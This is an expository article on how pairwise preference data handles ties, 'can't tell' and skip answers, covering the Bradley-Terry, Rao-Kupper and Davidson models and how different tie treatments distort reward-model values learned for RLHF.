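# Indifference, tie and abstention options in pairwise preference queries

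## Pairwise queries and the answers they allow

A pairwise query asks a person which of two options is better. Psychologists and statisticians have analysed answers to such queries since the 1920s, on subjects including drinks, lotteries and moral values, and AI developers now collect them in large numbers to train and rank language models. In the strictest form, called forced choice, the respondent must pick one of the options. Many versions also accept an abstention, an answer that picks neither, under labels such as "about equal", "can't tell" or "skip". Analysts must then decide what the abstention meant.

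*MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a website where clinicians ask two anonymous language models the same question and read the answers side by side. A clinician might ask how long a patient should stay on two clot-preventing drugs after receiving a stent in the left coronary artery. Suppose answer A runs to a page, with caveats about bleeding, while answer B gives only a number of months. The clinician can prefer A, prefer B, declare a tie or prefer neither. By November 2025 the site had collected 1,571 such verdicts from 357 users, who took a median of 55 seconds over each pair.

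### Why ask for a comparison

People find it easier to compare two things than to rank a list, as Cattelan noted in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics. A comparison can also separate two items that the same person would label "like". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They found that in some domains people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores. Their contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query.

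Absolute verdicts also drift over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous language models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, which accounts for most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. People had raised their standard without changing their minds about which model was better.

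A drawback of pairwise comparisons is that they have no zero point. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical answers to every query even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all.

For language models, the answers are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coyne (2026) describes the simplest version in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators rank possible outputs, and the developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. The developers then fit a reward model to the rankings and adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. A reward model is a function that assigns a score to any possible output, including outputs that nobody has compared. Economists would call such a function, fitted to a person's choices, a utility function.

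### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, an analyst needs an assumption about how values produce choices. The most common one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each option a value, and let d be the value difference, the value of the first option minus the value of the second. Then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

At d = 0 the probability is 0.50. At d = 1 it is 0.73, and at d = 2 it is 0.88. Negative differences mirror these figures, so d = −1 gives 0.27. Each extra unit of d multiplies the odds in favour of the first option by about 2.7. (An older model, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, uses the normal distribution in place of this logistic curve.)

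Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate d from recorded choices. If 73 of 100 clinicians choose answer A, the value of d that makes this result most probable is ln(73/27), or about 1. With many options and overlapping pairs, the analyst searches for the set of values that makes all the recorded choices jointly most probable. A reward model replaces the list of values with a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a score. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the choice the person made. If the network scores A 2 points above B, the loss is 0.13 when the clinician picks A and 2.13 when she picks B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together.

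The formula uses only the differences between values, so adding 10 to every value changes no prediction. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting one option's value to zero. For the same reason, the model cannot represent the judgement that both answers are bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions: a single number sums up everything the person cares about, preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and it makes no difference which annotator answers. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

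### Forced choice and the coin flip

If a clinician finds the two stent answers exactly equal but has only two buttons, then d = 0 and the model predicts that she presses A half the time. When she presses A, the database holds the same entry as it would for a colleague who thought B was dangerous. Her indifference shows up only if she answers many times, as an even split between A and B.

If indifferent respondents are equally likely to choose either answer, their choices do not bias the result on average. A hundred indifferent clinicians will choose each answer about fifty times, and the fitted d will be close to zero, as it should be. However, fifty clinicians who would always choose A and fifty who would always choose B produce the same data, as do a hundred who understand neither answer and guess. A respondent without an opinion who always clicks on the left also creates a false preference,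 unless the designers shuffle the positions, as in the physician evaluation in *MedSonor* (2026), a paper on medical models that process audio.

It is hard to say how many of the answers in a real dataset are random. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes apathetic votes, by users who have no incentive to take care, from arbitrary votes, on responses that are hard to tell apart, but it treats their frequency as a hypothesis and simulates the damage. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

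Comparing two items does not in itself require a forced choice. In Potato, a free annotation tool, the tie button is an optional setting, according to the manual page *Pairwise Comparison Annotation*, so whoever configures the task decides whether respondents must pick one of the two items.

### What the other buttons mean

The labels in use differ in what a respondent literally claims by choosing them.

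| Answer | What the respondent claims | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "About equal", "equally good" | The two options have the same or nearly the same value | How close they are |
| "No preference" | Neither option attracts the respondent more | Whether the respondent weighed them at all |
| "Can't tell", "unable to compare" | The respondent has no verdict | Which option is better, and whether someone else could tell |
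| "Skip" | Nothing about the options | Everything, including whether the respondent read them |
| "Both bad" | Each option falls below some standard | Which of the two is better |
| "Flip a coin" | Chance may decide | Whether the options are equal, or the respondent cannot or will not judge |

A tie is a recorded answer of the "about equal" kind. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. Ties were more common where the two models were more evenly matched (the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575). One would expect this if most voters who chose a tie found the responses nearly equal, but it could also happen because evenly matched models produce more pairs of responses that leave a voter torn.

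Two answers can tie even when both are bad. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which uses a language model to judge medical answers, the instructions define "same" to include two answers that are wrong in the same way. Two equally dangerous replies about the stent would therefore count as a tie.

The answer "no preference" is vaguer. In Cattelan's running example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities, pair by pair, as places to spend a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 26 of them had no preference, and between Milan and Barcelona, 67 had none. A student could give that answer after studying both programmes and finding them equal, or without having looked at either. The dataset also lacks answers from 91 students on Paris and Milan, but these gaps don't indicate anything about preference because the students overlooked the question by accident.

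Christiano and colleagues let contractors say either that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded the first answer as a label split evenly between the clips, and left the pair out of the data if the contractor gave the second. Other designs combine judgments with abstentions. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a tie as two equally good responses but gives annotators a single button for "both bad / cannot judge". A clinician who knows that both stent answers are wrong is therefore recorded the same way as one who cannot judge them.

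A "both bad" vote is easy to mistake for a tie. In Chen and colleagues' account, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of what she will accept, though it may still be much better than the other. Consistent with this, the share of "both are bad" votes in their data grew as the share of decisive votes fell, while the share of ties did not change. This suggests that many of the voters who chose "both are bad" could have named a winner.

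Annotators often skip a task because the project's rules require it, so a skip is weak evidence of what they prefer. Toloka's *Modeling human preference*, a data-labelling company's account of one of its own projects, reports that annotators had instructions to skip any task that would take over 30 minutes or needed university-level knowledge of a specific field. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, annotators must flag requests for medical, legal or financial advice and leave them unrated. An annotator with a firm opinion on the stent answers would have to skip them in either project.

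### Recorded answers and states of mind

The same recorded answer can reflect different states of mind. For example, five clinicians might all decline to choose between A and B for different reasons.

One person has checked both answers, weighed length against caveats, and concluded that they are equally good. This settled judgement is indifference. For another person, A is slightly better by her own standards, but the difference is too small for her to notice. She may be unable to distinguish her situation from indifference, and "about equal" would be a sincere answer. Statistical models of ties often start from cases like hers. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model*, for example, describes the tie parameter in the Rao-Kupper model as the judge's threshold of sensory perception.

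The psychiatrist in the group does not know the current guidance on stents. She lacks knowledge that half an hour with the literature might supply. The cardiologist knows the guidance but faces a conflict. He thinks that the caveats in A could prevent a serious bleed and that B is the answer a hurried colleague would actually read, and he has no way to weigh one against the other. Further reading may not help him. The fifth clinician has a preference but will not give it, perhaps because she is in a hurry or does not want her name near a treatment decision. Her problem is unwillingness to choose. The psychiatrist, the cardiologist and the clinician who cannot perceive the difference all have some form of inability to judge.

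A respondent in any of the five states might press "tie", and under forced choice all of these respondents would be recorded as voting for A or B. Free-text comments help a little. One MedArena user wrote "Essentially a tie, but clearer formatting", and another wrote "Would prefer B, but sources not given". A third wrote that both models were wrong and gave the correct reading of the microscope image. But only 153 of the 1,571 verdicts came with a reason, so for the rest the button press is the only evidence of what the user thought.

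Disagreement between people doesn't show conflict in the cardiologist's sense, which happens within one person. To check the quality of the votes, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had experts judge 160 of the site's comparisons again. Experts and ordinary users agreed in 72% to 83% of cases, and the paper notes that sometimes either answer can be argued to be better, depending on the evaluator's preferences. Two evaluators who choose opposite answers may each be quite certain.

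*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) proposes an interface that lets annotators distinguish neutrality from uncertainty. They use sliders to mark how far they support a response and how far they oppose it, and the software displays the remainder of 100% as hesitation. In the paper's worked examples, a neutral annotator gives 40% support and 40% opposition, leaving 20% hesitation, while an uncertain one gives 30% support and 20% opposition, leaving 50%. The scheme relies on annotators being able to tell whether they are neutral or uncertain.

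The meaning of an abstention also depends on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' judgement to new cases, those who supply independent evidence, and those who have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. If we extend this distinction to abstentions, "can't tell" would mean "I don't know what you would want" from an annotator applying the designers' judgement, and "I have no evidence" from one supplying evidence. From a representative, it would be close to declining to vote.

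### What a learner gains from an answer

So far the queries have come from a fixed list or been chosen at random. An active learner instead chooses each query based on what it expects to learn from the answer. It keeps a probability distribution over the respondent's possible values and updates it after each answer. The new probability of each hypothesis about those values is proportional to its old probability times the chance of that answer if the hypothesis is true. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to robots that learn how a user wants them to move.

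Entropy is the standard measure of the learner's uncertainty for comparing queries. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all hypotheses, in bits, where p is the probability of each hypothesis. Suppose the clinician values either thoroughness, in which case d = 2 for the stent answers, or brevity, in which case d = −2. At even odds the entropy is 1 bit. If she picks A, the probability of thoroughness rises from 0.50 to 0.88 and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits. If she picks B, the probability of brevity rises to 0.88 and the entropy falls by the same amount. The information gain of a query is the expected drop in entropy, here 0.47 bits. With differences of 1 and −1 it would be 0.16 bits, because her choices would be noisier.

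If the respondent would find two answers equal under both hypotheses, she picks A half the time either way, so her choice leaves the learner's probabilities unchanged and the information gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues explain the contrast with the stent pair by rewriting information gain as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the respondent's values. The learner starts with one bit of uncertainty about the answer for both pairs. The part due to noise in her choice, which would remain even if the learner knew her values, is 0.53 bits for the stent pair and the full bit for the equal pair. In their example, a robot asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but the user can hardly answer it.

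These sums assume that every answer is A or B. An "about equal" button adds a third possible answer, and the learner needs that answer's probability under each hypothesis before it can rate any query.

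## How the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models give a tie a probability

The Bradley-Terry model splits all the probability between two answers, which leaves none for "about equal". To give that answer a probability, an analyst has to assume something about when people use it. Most current work relies on one of two assumptions. The Rao-Kupper model (1967) assumes that people report a tie when the difference they perceive is too small. The Davidson model (1970) assumes that the chance of a tie follows from the chances of the two choices by a fixed rule.

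### A band around zero

In Thurstone's model, a judge perceives the value difference d plus random noise, and picks the first option if the sum is above zero. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, objected that this assumes judges can perceive every difference, however small. Other methods either ignored ties or divided them between the tied items, equally or at random. The thesis proposed that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference lies between −t and t. W. A. Glenn and H. A. David published a model of this kind in 1960.

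Suppose d is 0.5 for the clinician, so she values A slightly more than B, and her band runs from −1 to 1. If the noise is +0.2, she perceives a difference of 0.7 and reports a tie. If it is +0.8, she perceives 1.3 and picks A. If it is −1.8, she perceives −1.3 and picks B, despite valuing A more. She can therefore give all three answers to the same query on different occasions, and a wider band makes ties more likely.

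Glenn and David kept Thurstone's normal distribution for the noise, so their probabilities are areas under a normal curve, which have no simple formula.

### The Rao-Kupper model

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added the same band to the Bradley-Terry model, where the noise follows a logistic distribution. Their reason was that some judges' "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences, as quoted by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

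Call it a win when the respondent picks the first option and a loss when she picks the second. Let δ be the threshold, the edge of the band. She picks the first option when d plus noise is greater than δ, which means that the noise is greater than δ − d. Logistic noise exceeds a number x with probability 1 / (1 + exp(x)), so

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))

She picks the second option when d plus noise is below −δ. The logistic curve is symmetric, so

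P(loss) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))

A tie takes up the remaining probability. To simplify 1 − P(win) − P(loss), write a for exp(δ − d) and b for exp(δ + d). Over a common denominator the expression becomes (ab − 1) / ((1 + a)(1 + b)). The d cancels in the product ab, which equals exp(2δ), and so

P(tie) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(win) × P(loss)

When δ = 0, the first factor is zero, so ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. For any larger δ, ties are most likely at d = 0, where their probability is (exp(δ) − 1) / (exp(δ) + 1). Many papers report exp(δ) as the tie parameter, so a published value of 1.5 corresponds to a δ of about 0.4. Reward-learning researchers took this form of the model from a 1977 paper by Krishnan.

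### The Davidson model

Roger Davidson started in 1970 from a rule about choice probabilities. Under Luce's choice axiom, a principle from 1959, the relative chances of choosing A and B do not depend on what else is available. In the Bradley-Terry model the ratio of wins to losses is exp(d). If the axiom holds, a tie button should leave that ratio alone:

P(win) / P(loss) = exp(d)

This condition doesn't determine how many ties there are. Davidson added the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two, the square root of their product. With ν (the Greek letter nu) as the constant of proportionality,

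P(tie) = ν × √(P(win) × P(loss))

To combine the two conditions, write P(win) as k × exp(d/2) and P(loss) as k × exp(−d/2). Their ratio is exp(d), as the axiom demands. Their geometric mean is k, so P(tie) is νk. The three probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes k:

P(win) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

P(loss) has exp(−d/2) on top and P(tie) has ν. With ν = 0 this is again the Bradley-Terry model.

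*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) reports that Davidson justified the geometric mean on the grounds that logarithms place the options on a linear scale of merit. On that scale a geometric mean becomes an ordinary average, so the tie can be pictured as a third option whose value lies midway between A and B, shifted by ln ν.

The parameter ν also has a direct reading. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that two options of equal value tie with probability ν / (2 + ν). At ν = 2, for example, half of all answers to such a pair are ties. (Some authors write 2ν where the formulas here have ν, which halves the published number.)

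### The same query under both models

The two models predict the same share of ties at d = 0 when ν = exp(δ) − 1. If δ = 1, then ν = e − 1, or about 1.72, and the share is 46%. The predictions separate as d grows. All figures in the table are rounded.

| Value difference d | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 27%, 46%, 27% |
| 1 | 50%, 38%, 12% | 41%, 43%, 15% |
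| 2 | 73%, 22%, 5% | 57%, 36%, 8% |
| 4 | 95%, 4%, 1% | 80%, 19%, 1% |

At d = 2, the ratio of wins to losses is exp(2), or about 7.4, in both the Bradley-Terry and Davidson models, but 15.4 in the Rao-Kupper model. Suppose a hundred clinicians, all with d = 2, answer first without a tie button and then with one. Without it, 88 pick A and 12 pick B. Under Davidson's model, 36% of each group switch to the tie button when it is added, so the ratio of A to B among the rest stays the same. Under the Rao-Kupper model, about 17% of those who picked A switch, compared with 60% of those who picked B. A clinician with d = 2 picks B only when the noise outweighs her values, usually by a small margin, so her perceived difference usually falls inside the band. Most picks of A come from perceived differences well above zero, outside the band.

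Whether the choice axiom is a reasonable requirement depends partly on why people choose a tie. If ties come from weak impressions, removing them should make the remaining choices more reliable and so change the ratio of wins to losses. A constant ratio is more plausible if people press the tie button for reasons unrelated to the strength of their impression. An experimenter could check by giving the button to a random half of the respondents and comparing the ratio in the two halves.

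The tie rate also falls more slowly with d in Davidson's model. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the win and loss probabilities, so when the ratio of losses to wins falls by a factor of 100, the ratio of ties to wins falls by only a factor of 10. For large d, each extra unit of d divides the Davidson tie rate by about 1.6 and the Rao-Kupper rate by about 2.7. The Rao-Kupper tie rate falls as fast as the loss rate because a tie and a loss both require noise large enough to cancel most of d. At δ = 1, Rao-Kupper ties are never more than 6.4 times as common as losses. Davidson ties outnumber losses by 13 to 1 at d = 4, and the ratio keeps growing with d.

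In practice, the choice between the models may matter less than this suggests. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a translation model with each formula and used the trained models to label new pairs of translations as clear wins or ties. At the best setting, the Rao-Kupper version labelled 73.1% of pairs correctly and the Davidson version 73.8%. However, they defined ties as pairs with nearly equal scores on an automatic quality metric, so the result is weak evidence of how people use a tie button.

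### Estimating the threshold along with the values

Suppose 100 clinicians compare the stent answers, and 73 prefer A, 22 report a tie and 5 prefer B. For a single pair, the analyst can solve the formulas directly. In the Rao-Kupper model, d − δ is the log-odds of a win, ln(73/27), and −d − δ is the log-odds of a loss, ln(5/95), so d is 1.97 and δ is 0.97. In Davidson's model, d is ln(73/5), or 2.68, and ν is 22 / √(73 × 5), or 1.15.

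Both models fit these counts exactly, so one pair isn't enough to tell which is right. Their estimates of d differ by more than a third, so values from one model can't be compared with values from the other. Testing the models requires many pairs that share one δ or ν, because a single number must then fit the tie rates of both close and lopsided pairs.

With many options, the analyst again has to search for the best fit, now over the tie parameter as well as the values. Hunter's MM (minorization–maximization) procedure does this for both models. It maximises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data, which is awkward to maximise directly because some of its terms involve several values at once. The procedure replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current guess and is nowhere higher, so moving to the simpler function's maximum can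 never lower the log-likelihood. The values separate in the simpler function, so the analyst can maximise over each one alone. Each round updates the values with the tie parameter fixed, then the tie parameter with the values fixed, and the rounds continue until the numbers stop changing.

Firth and colleagues show that fitting Davidson's model requires only the total number of ties and, for each option, its number of wins plus half its number of ties. The best parameters are those for which the model's expected totals match the observed ones. If every option meets every other equally often, ranking the options by their fitted values gives the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν.

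Hunter proved that the procedure reaches a unique best fit if the data contain at least one tie and if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other. An option that wins all its comparisons violates the second condition. Any increase in its value makes the data more probable, so its estimate grows without limit. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, provide algorithms for finding such cases before fitting. One remedy is a prior, an initial assumption that pulls extreme values back. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which uses Rao-Kupper strengths of moral arguments as a training signal for a language model, adds a prior because some arguments in its tournaments never lose and others never win.

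Faster methods for fitting these models now exist. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) extends a sped-up version of MM to the Rao-Kupper model, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) fits both tie models with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine.

Some researchers choose the tie parameter instead of estimating it. Chen, Yang and colleagues assumed that equally good items tie half the time, which corresponds to a δ of 1.10 and a ν of 2. Human judges can declare ties far less often. In *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, Agresti (1992) notes that Glenn and David, Rao and Kupper, and Davidson all illustrated their models with an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. Only 43 of the 300 answers were ties. In *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons*,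 Noor and Aslam (2013) fitted the Rao-Kupper model to these data and estimated δ at between 0.36 and 0.40, which means two equally good ribbons would tie in 18% to 20% of comparisons.

The model fit the secretaries' votes well. For the best and worst ribbons, it predicted 24.7 votes for the better one, 2.5 ties and 2.9 votes for the worse one, and the actual counts were 26, 3 and 1. The largest error was for ribbons 1 and 3, where the model predicted 8 votes for ribbon 1 but only 3 secretaries chose it. If the model were correct, the total misfit over all ten pairs would be at least as large as the one observed 78% of the time.

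### When respondents have different thresholds

Using a single δ for the ribbon data assumes that all 30 secretaries are equally willing to declare a tie. Suppose that half of a group of clinicians are decisive, with δ = 0.2, and half are cautious, with δ = 2. When two answers are equally good, the decisive clinicians report a tie 10% of the time and the cautious ones 76%. The pooled rate is 43%, which a model with one shared threshold would reproduce with δ = 0.92.

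That number is wrong for every clinician, and it also doesn't fit the group as a whole. With it, the model predicts 20% ties at d = 2 and 4% at d = 4, while the group produces 26% and 6%. The cautious clinicians still report ties on pairs where the decisive ones no longer do, so the pooled rate falls more slowly than any Rao-Kupper curve that starts at the same rate. An analyst might take the slow fall as evidence for Davidson's model even though every clinician in the group follows Rao and Kupper's.

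The damage is greater if the analyst wants to know what each person values. A cautious clinician with d = 2 picks A half the time and reports a tie 48% of the time. Using the shared threshold, the analyst would estimate her value difference at 1.1. The estimate for a decisive colleague with the same values would be 2.6, so the analyst would mistake a difference in how they use the tie button for a difference in their values.

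The obvious fix is to estimate a separate δ for each respondent, but this requires many answers per person. MedArena's users averaged about four verdicts each, which is too few to separate a clinician's threshold from her values. This can't be done for the ribbons, because Agresti reports that each secretary's ratings were not available separately.

Pooling also overstates the strength of the evidence, because several answers from one person are not independent. Agresti had 53 graduate students compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. When he treated the answers as independent, they showed a difference between the drinks (test statistic 7.79, p = 0.02). When he allowed for dependence between each student's answers, the statistic fell to 3.41 and p rose to 0.18.

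### Graded answers

Some interfaces let people say how much better one option is. The secretaries had seven possible answers, from a strong preference for one ribbon through "no preference" to a strong preference for the other. The threshold idea extends easily to such scales by replacing the single band around zero with several bands along the line of perceived differences, one for each answer. In *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986), Tutz developed a general model for ordered answers that includes tie models as special cases.

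Agresti fitted a version with logistic noise to the ribbon data, and its boundaries are at 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40 on either side of zero. A secretary who perceives a difference below 0.37 reports no preference. She reports a mild preference between 0.37 and 0.83, a moderate one up to 2.40, and a strong one beyond that. Merging the three grades on each side gives the Rao-Kupper model with δ = 0.37, which agrees with the estimates Noor and Aslam obtained from the three-answer data.

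He also fitted a second model, in which the value difference determines the odds between each answer and the next one on the scale. With three answers, this is equivalent to Davidson's model. With seven, the odds that a mild preference between the best and worst ribbons favours the better one are 3.4 to 1. Squaring this gives the odds for a moderate preference, 11.5 to 1, and cubing it gives the odds for a strong preference, 38.9 to 1.

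The ribbon data fit both families about equally well. Agresti's measure of misfit is 49.8 for the model with bands and 48.2 for the model with adjacent odds, where a correct model would average about 53. Three hundred comparisons are too few to tell the two families apart when both have several adjustable boundaries.

Graded answers give the analyst more information per query than a tie button alone. But respondents must agree on what "mild" and "moderate" mean, so differing thresholds are now a problem at three boundaries.

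### Tie rates that depend on the items

Equally strong items can differ in how often they tie. Butler and Whelan cite a finding by Joe (1990) that some chess players draw more games than others, even after allowing for their opponents' strength. Butler and Whelan therefore give each player a separate ν and use the geometric mean of the two players' values for each game. Two equally strong players would draw 67% of their games if both had a ν of 4, and 33% if both had a ν of 1. If one had a ν of 4 and the other a ν of 1, the geometric mean would be 2 and they would draw 50%.

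The same problem appears in rankings of language models. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) recommends ranking them with Davidson's model instead of the common practice of counting a tie as half a win, but it keeps a single ν. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that a single parameter was not enough for Chatbot Arena. When they fitted the original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to the votes, the errors on ties exceeded 10%.

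Ameli and colleagues gave each pair of language models its own threshold. Because 150 models form 11,175 pairs, a free parameter for every pair would invite overfitting. They therefore made each pair's threshold the sum of a contribution from each model, and described every model by a short list of numbers. With one number per model, 150 parameters replace the 11,175. They also considered multiplying the contributions, but then a low contribution from one model would suppress the threshold for all its pairs.

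They report that this change reduced the errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount. Extra parameters always help a model fit the data used to estimate them, but a gain this large suggests that tie rates on Chatbot Arena depend on more than the difference in strength. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) later used the method to rank recommender systems from synthetic preferences.

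### Ties without closeness

In the original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, the probability of a tie depends only on the value difference d once the analyst has fixed δ or ν. Two queries with the same value difference have the same chance of a tie, whether or not the respondent understands them. The Rao-Kupper threshold represents one limit on discernment, but failures to perceive a difference become rare as the difference grows. Neither model can represent a respondent who cannot judge a large difference because she lacks knowledge or faces a conflict.

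Suppose the psychiatrist who doesn't know the guidance on stents presses "about equal" on 80% of cardiology queries and seldom on psychiatric ones. With δ = 1, the probability of a tie is at most 46% for any value of d, so the best fit moves her cardiology values towards equality. The analyst would conclude that she finds the answers nearly as good as each other, when she has no view of them. To explain the 80%, δ would have to be at least 2.2, but at that threshold the model also predicts ties on more than half of the psychiatric queries with d = 2, where she has clear preferences.

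In a threshold model, representing her ignorance as extra noise would make her seem more decisive the less she knew. If the noise doubles while δ stays at 1, the share of ties at d = 0 falls from 46% to 24%, because a noisier perception lands outside the band more often. To produce "can't tell", a model would need to represent how much she trusts her own impression, which neither d nor δ does.

Subtracting one answer's score from the other's hides the cardiologist's conflict over the two stent answers. Suppose the caveats in A count for 5 units in its favour and the brevity of B counts for 5 units in its favour. If the comparison must be reduced to a single number, the difference d is 0, the same as for two copies of one answer. Both models then predict the same rate of ties for the two queries, although he would call the copies equal at once and might refuse to rank the stent answers at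 all.

Ameli and colleagues' model gives each pair its own threshold, so it can fit a high tie rate at any d. The threshold then no longer measures perception alone. A high threshold for two language models may mean that voters cannot perceive a difference between the models' answers, or that the models were often compared on subjects the voters did not know, and the estimate is the same in either case.

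## What dropping, splitting or forcing ties does to the learned values

Many analysts never use a tie model. They fit Bradley-Terry, which accepts only wins and losses, so they delete any other answers, count each one as half a win for both options, or avoid collecting them by forcing respondents to choose. Other analysts model ties with a formula such as Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's. These treatments can produce quite different values for the same respondents.

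### Two kinds of non-choice in 2017

Christiano and colleagues used two of these treatments together. They told contractors to click "tie" if two clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For the task of keeping a simulated pendulum upright, they warned contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen.

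They recorded a tie as an even label, which has the same effect as half a win for each clip. The network's loss on a tie is the average of its losses for the two possible choices. If it scores one clip 2 points above the other, those losses are 0.13 and 2.13, so the loss on the tie is 1.13. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, so every tie pulls the two scores together. They deleted "can't tell" answers, so those had no effect on the scores.

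This rule treats "tie" as evidence of equal value and "can't tell" as no evidence. The researchers tested many parts of their method by removing them one at a time, but not this rule. In some Atari experiments, a program stood in for the human and often declared a tie because neither clip contained any reward. They thought such ties were informative as long as they were not too common. The instructions for human contractors on the Atari games discouraged "can't tell" unless the person was truly confused, which is a mild form of forcing a choice.

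### One value difference, several estimates

Suppose again that a group of clinicians all have a value difference of 2 in favour of stent answer A, and that they have a tie button. If they follow the Rao-Kupper model with δ = 1, those who don't tie favour A by 15.4 to 1, so an analyst who deletes the ties gets a Bradley-Terry d of ln 15.4, or about 2.7. Splitting the ties equally between the two answers raises A's share of all votes from 73% to 84%, which gives a d of about 1.7.

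If they instead follow Davidson's model with ν = e − 1, deleting ties gives exactly 2, because ties don't change the ratio of wins to losses. Splitting ties raises A's share from 57% to 74%, which gives about 1.1.

| True d | Rao-Kupper, ties deleted | Rao-Kupper, ties split | Davidson, ties deleted | Davidson, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
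| 4 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The better option stays ahead in every cell, so someone who only wants to know which answer the group prefers can use either treatment. The size of the preference is less reliable, which matters when a developer trains a language model against the scores, because the gap between two scores determines how much the model gains by switching from one response to the other. Rescaling can't fully correct the gaps, because under Rao-Kupper, deleting ties stretches a difference of 1 by about 43% and a difference of 4 by about 24%.

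The effect of forcing depends on what clinicians do when they can't report a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model, clinicians who report a tie usually still lean slightly one way. If they follow that leaning, 88% of the group pick A and Bradley-Terry recovers the true 2. If they flip a coin instead, the estimate is 1.7 on average, the same as with splitting. Under Davidson's model, the corresponding estimates are 2 and 1.1. Forced choice can therefore be unbiased or as biased as splitting, and the analyst can't tell which because the database records only votes for A or B.

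Modelling the ties gives 2 if the analyst picks the right formula. The wrong formula does no better than the cruder treatments. For this single pair, fitting Davidson's formula to clinicians who follow the Rao-Kupper model gives 2.7, and the reverse gives 1.4. Each treatment is correct only under some assumption about why people decline to choose.

### When deletion is safe

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin set out a general condition for ignoring missing data, which he called "missing at random". It requires that, given the recorded data, the chance that an answer is missing does not depend on what the answer would have been.

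Here the missing answer is the choice a clinician would have made without a tie button. Under Davidson's model, the tie button removes the same share of A's and B's would-be votes, so the condition holds and deleting ties only reduces precision. Under the Rao-Kupper model, it removes a larger share of B's, so the condition fails and deleting ties inflates d.

Deletion can also change whose values the data represent. Suppose there are 50 cardiologists, 80% of whom prefer A, and 50 psychiatrists, 40% of whom would prefer A if they read up on stents. Every cardiologist votes, but 40 of the psychiatrists press "can't tell", and whether they do so is unrelated to which answer they would come to prefer. Of the 60 remaining votes, 44 (73%) are for A, although the figure for the whole group would be 60%. If the dataset records each person's specialty, the analyst can correct this by giving each of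 the ten psychiatrists who voted five times the weight. Without that record, the missing answers lean towards B for a reason the data don't show, and the condition fails.

Dropping pairs is less harmful when the pendulum is off-screen. Whether a contractor can judge a clip depends mostly on what the clip shows, and the researchers have the clip. Dropping these pairs therefore need not bias the remaining comparisons, though it leaves the network with less data on behavior near the edge of the screen.

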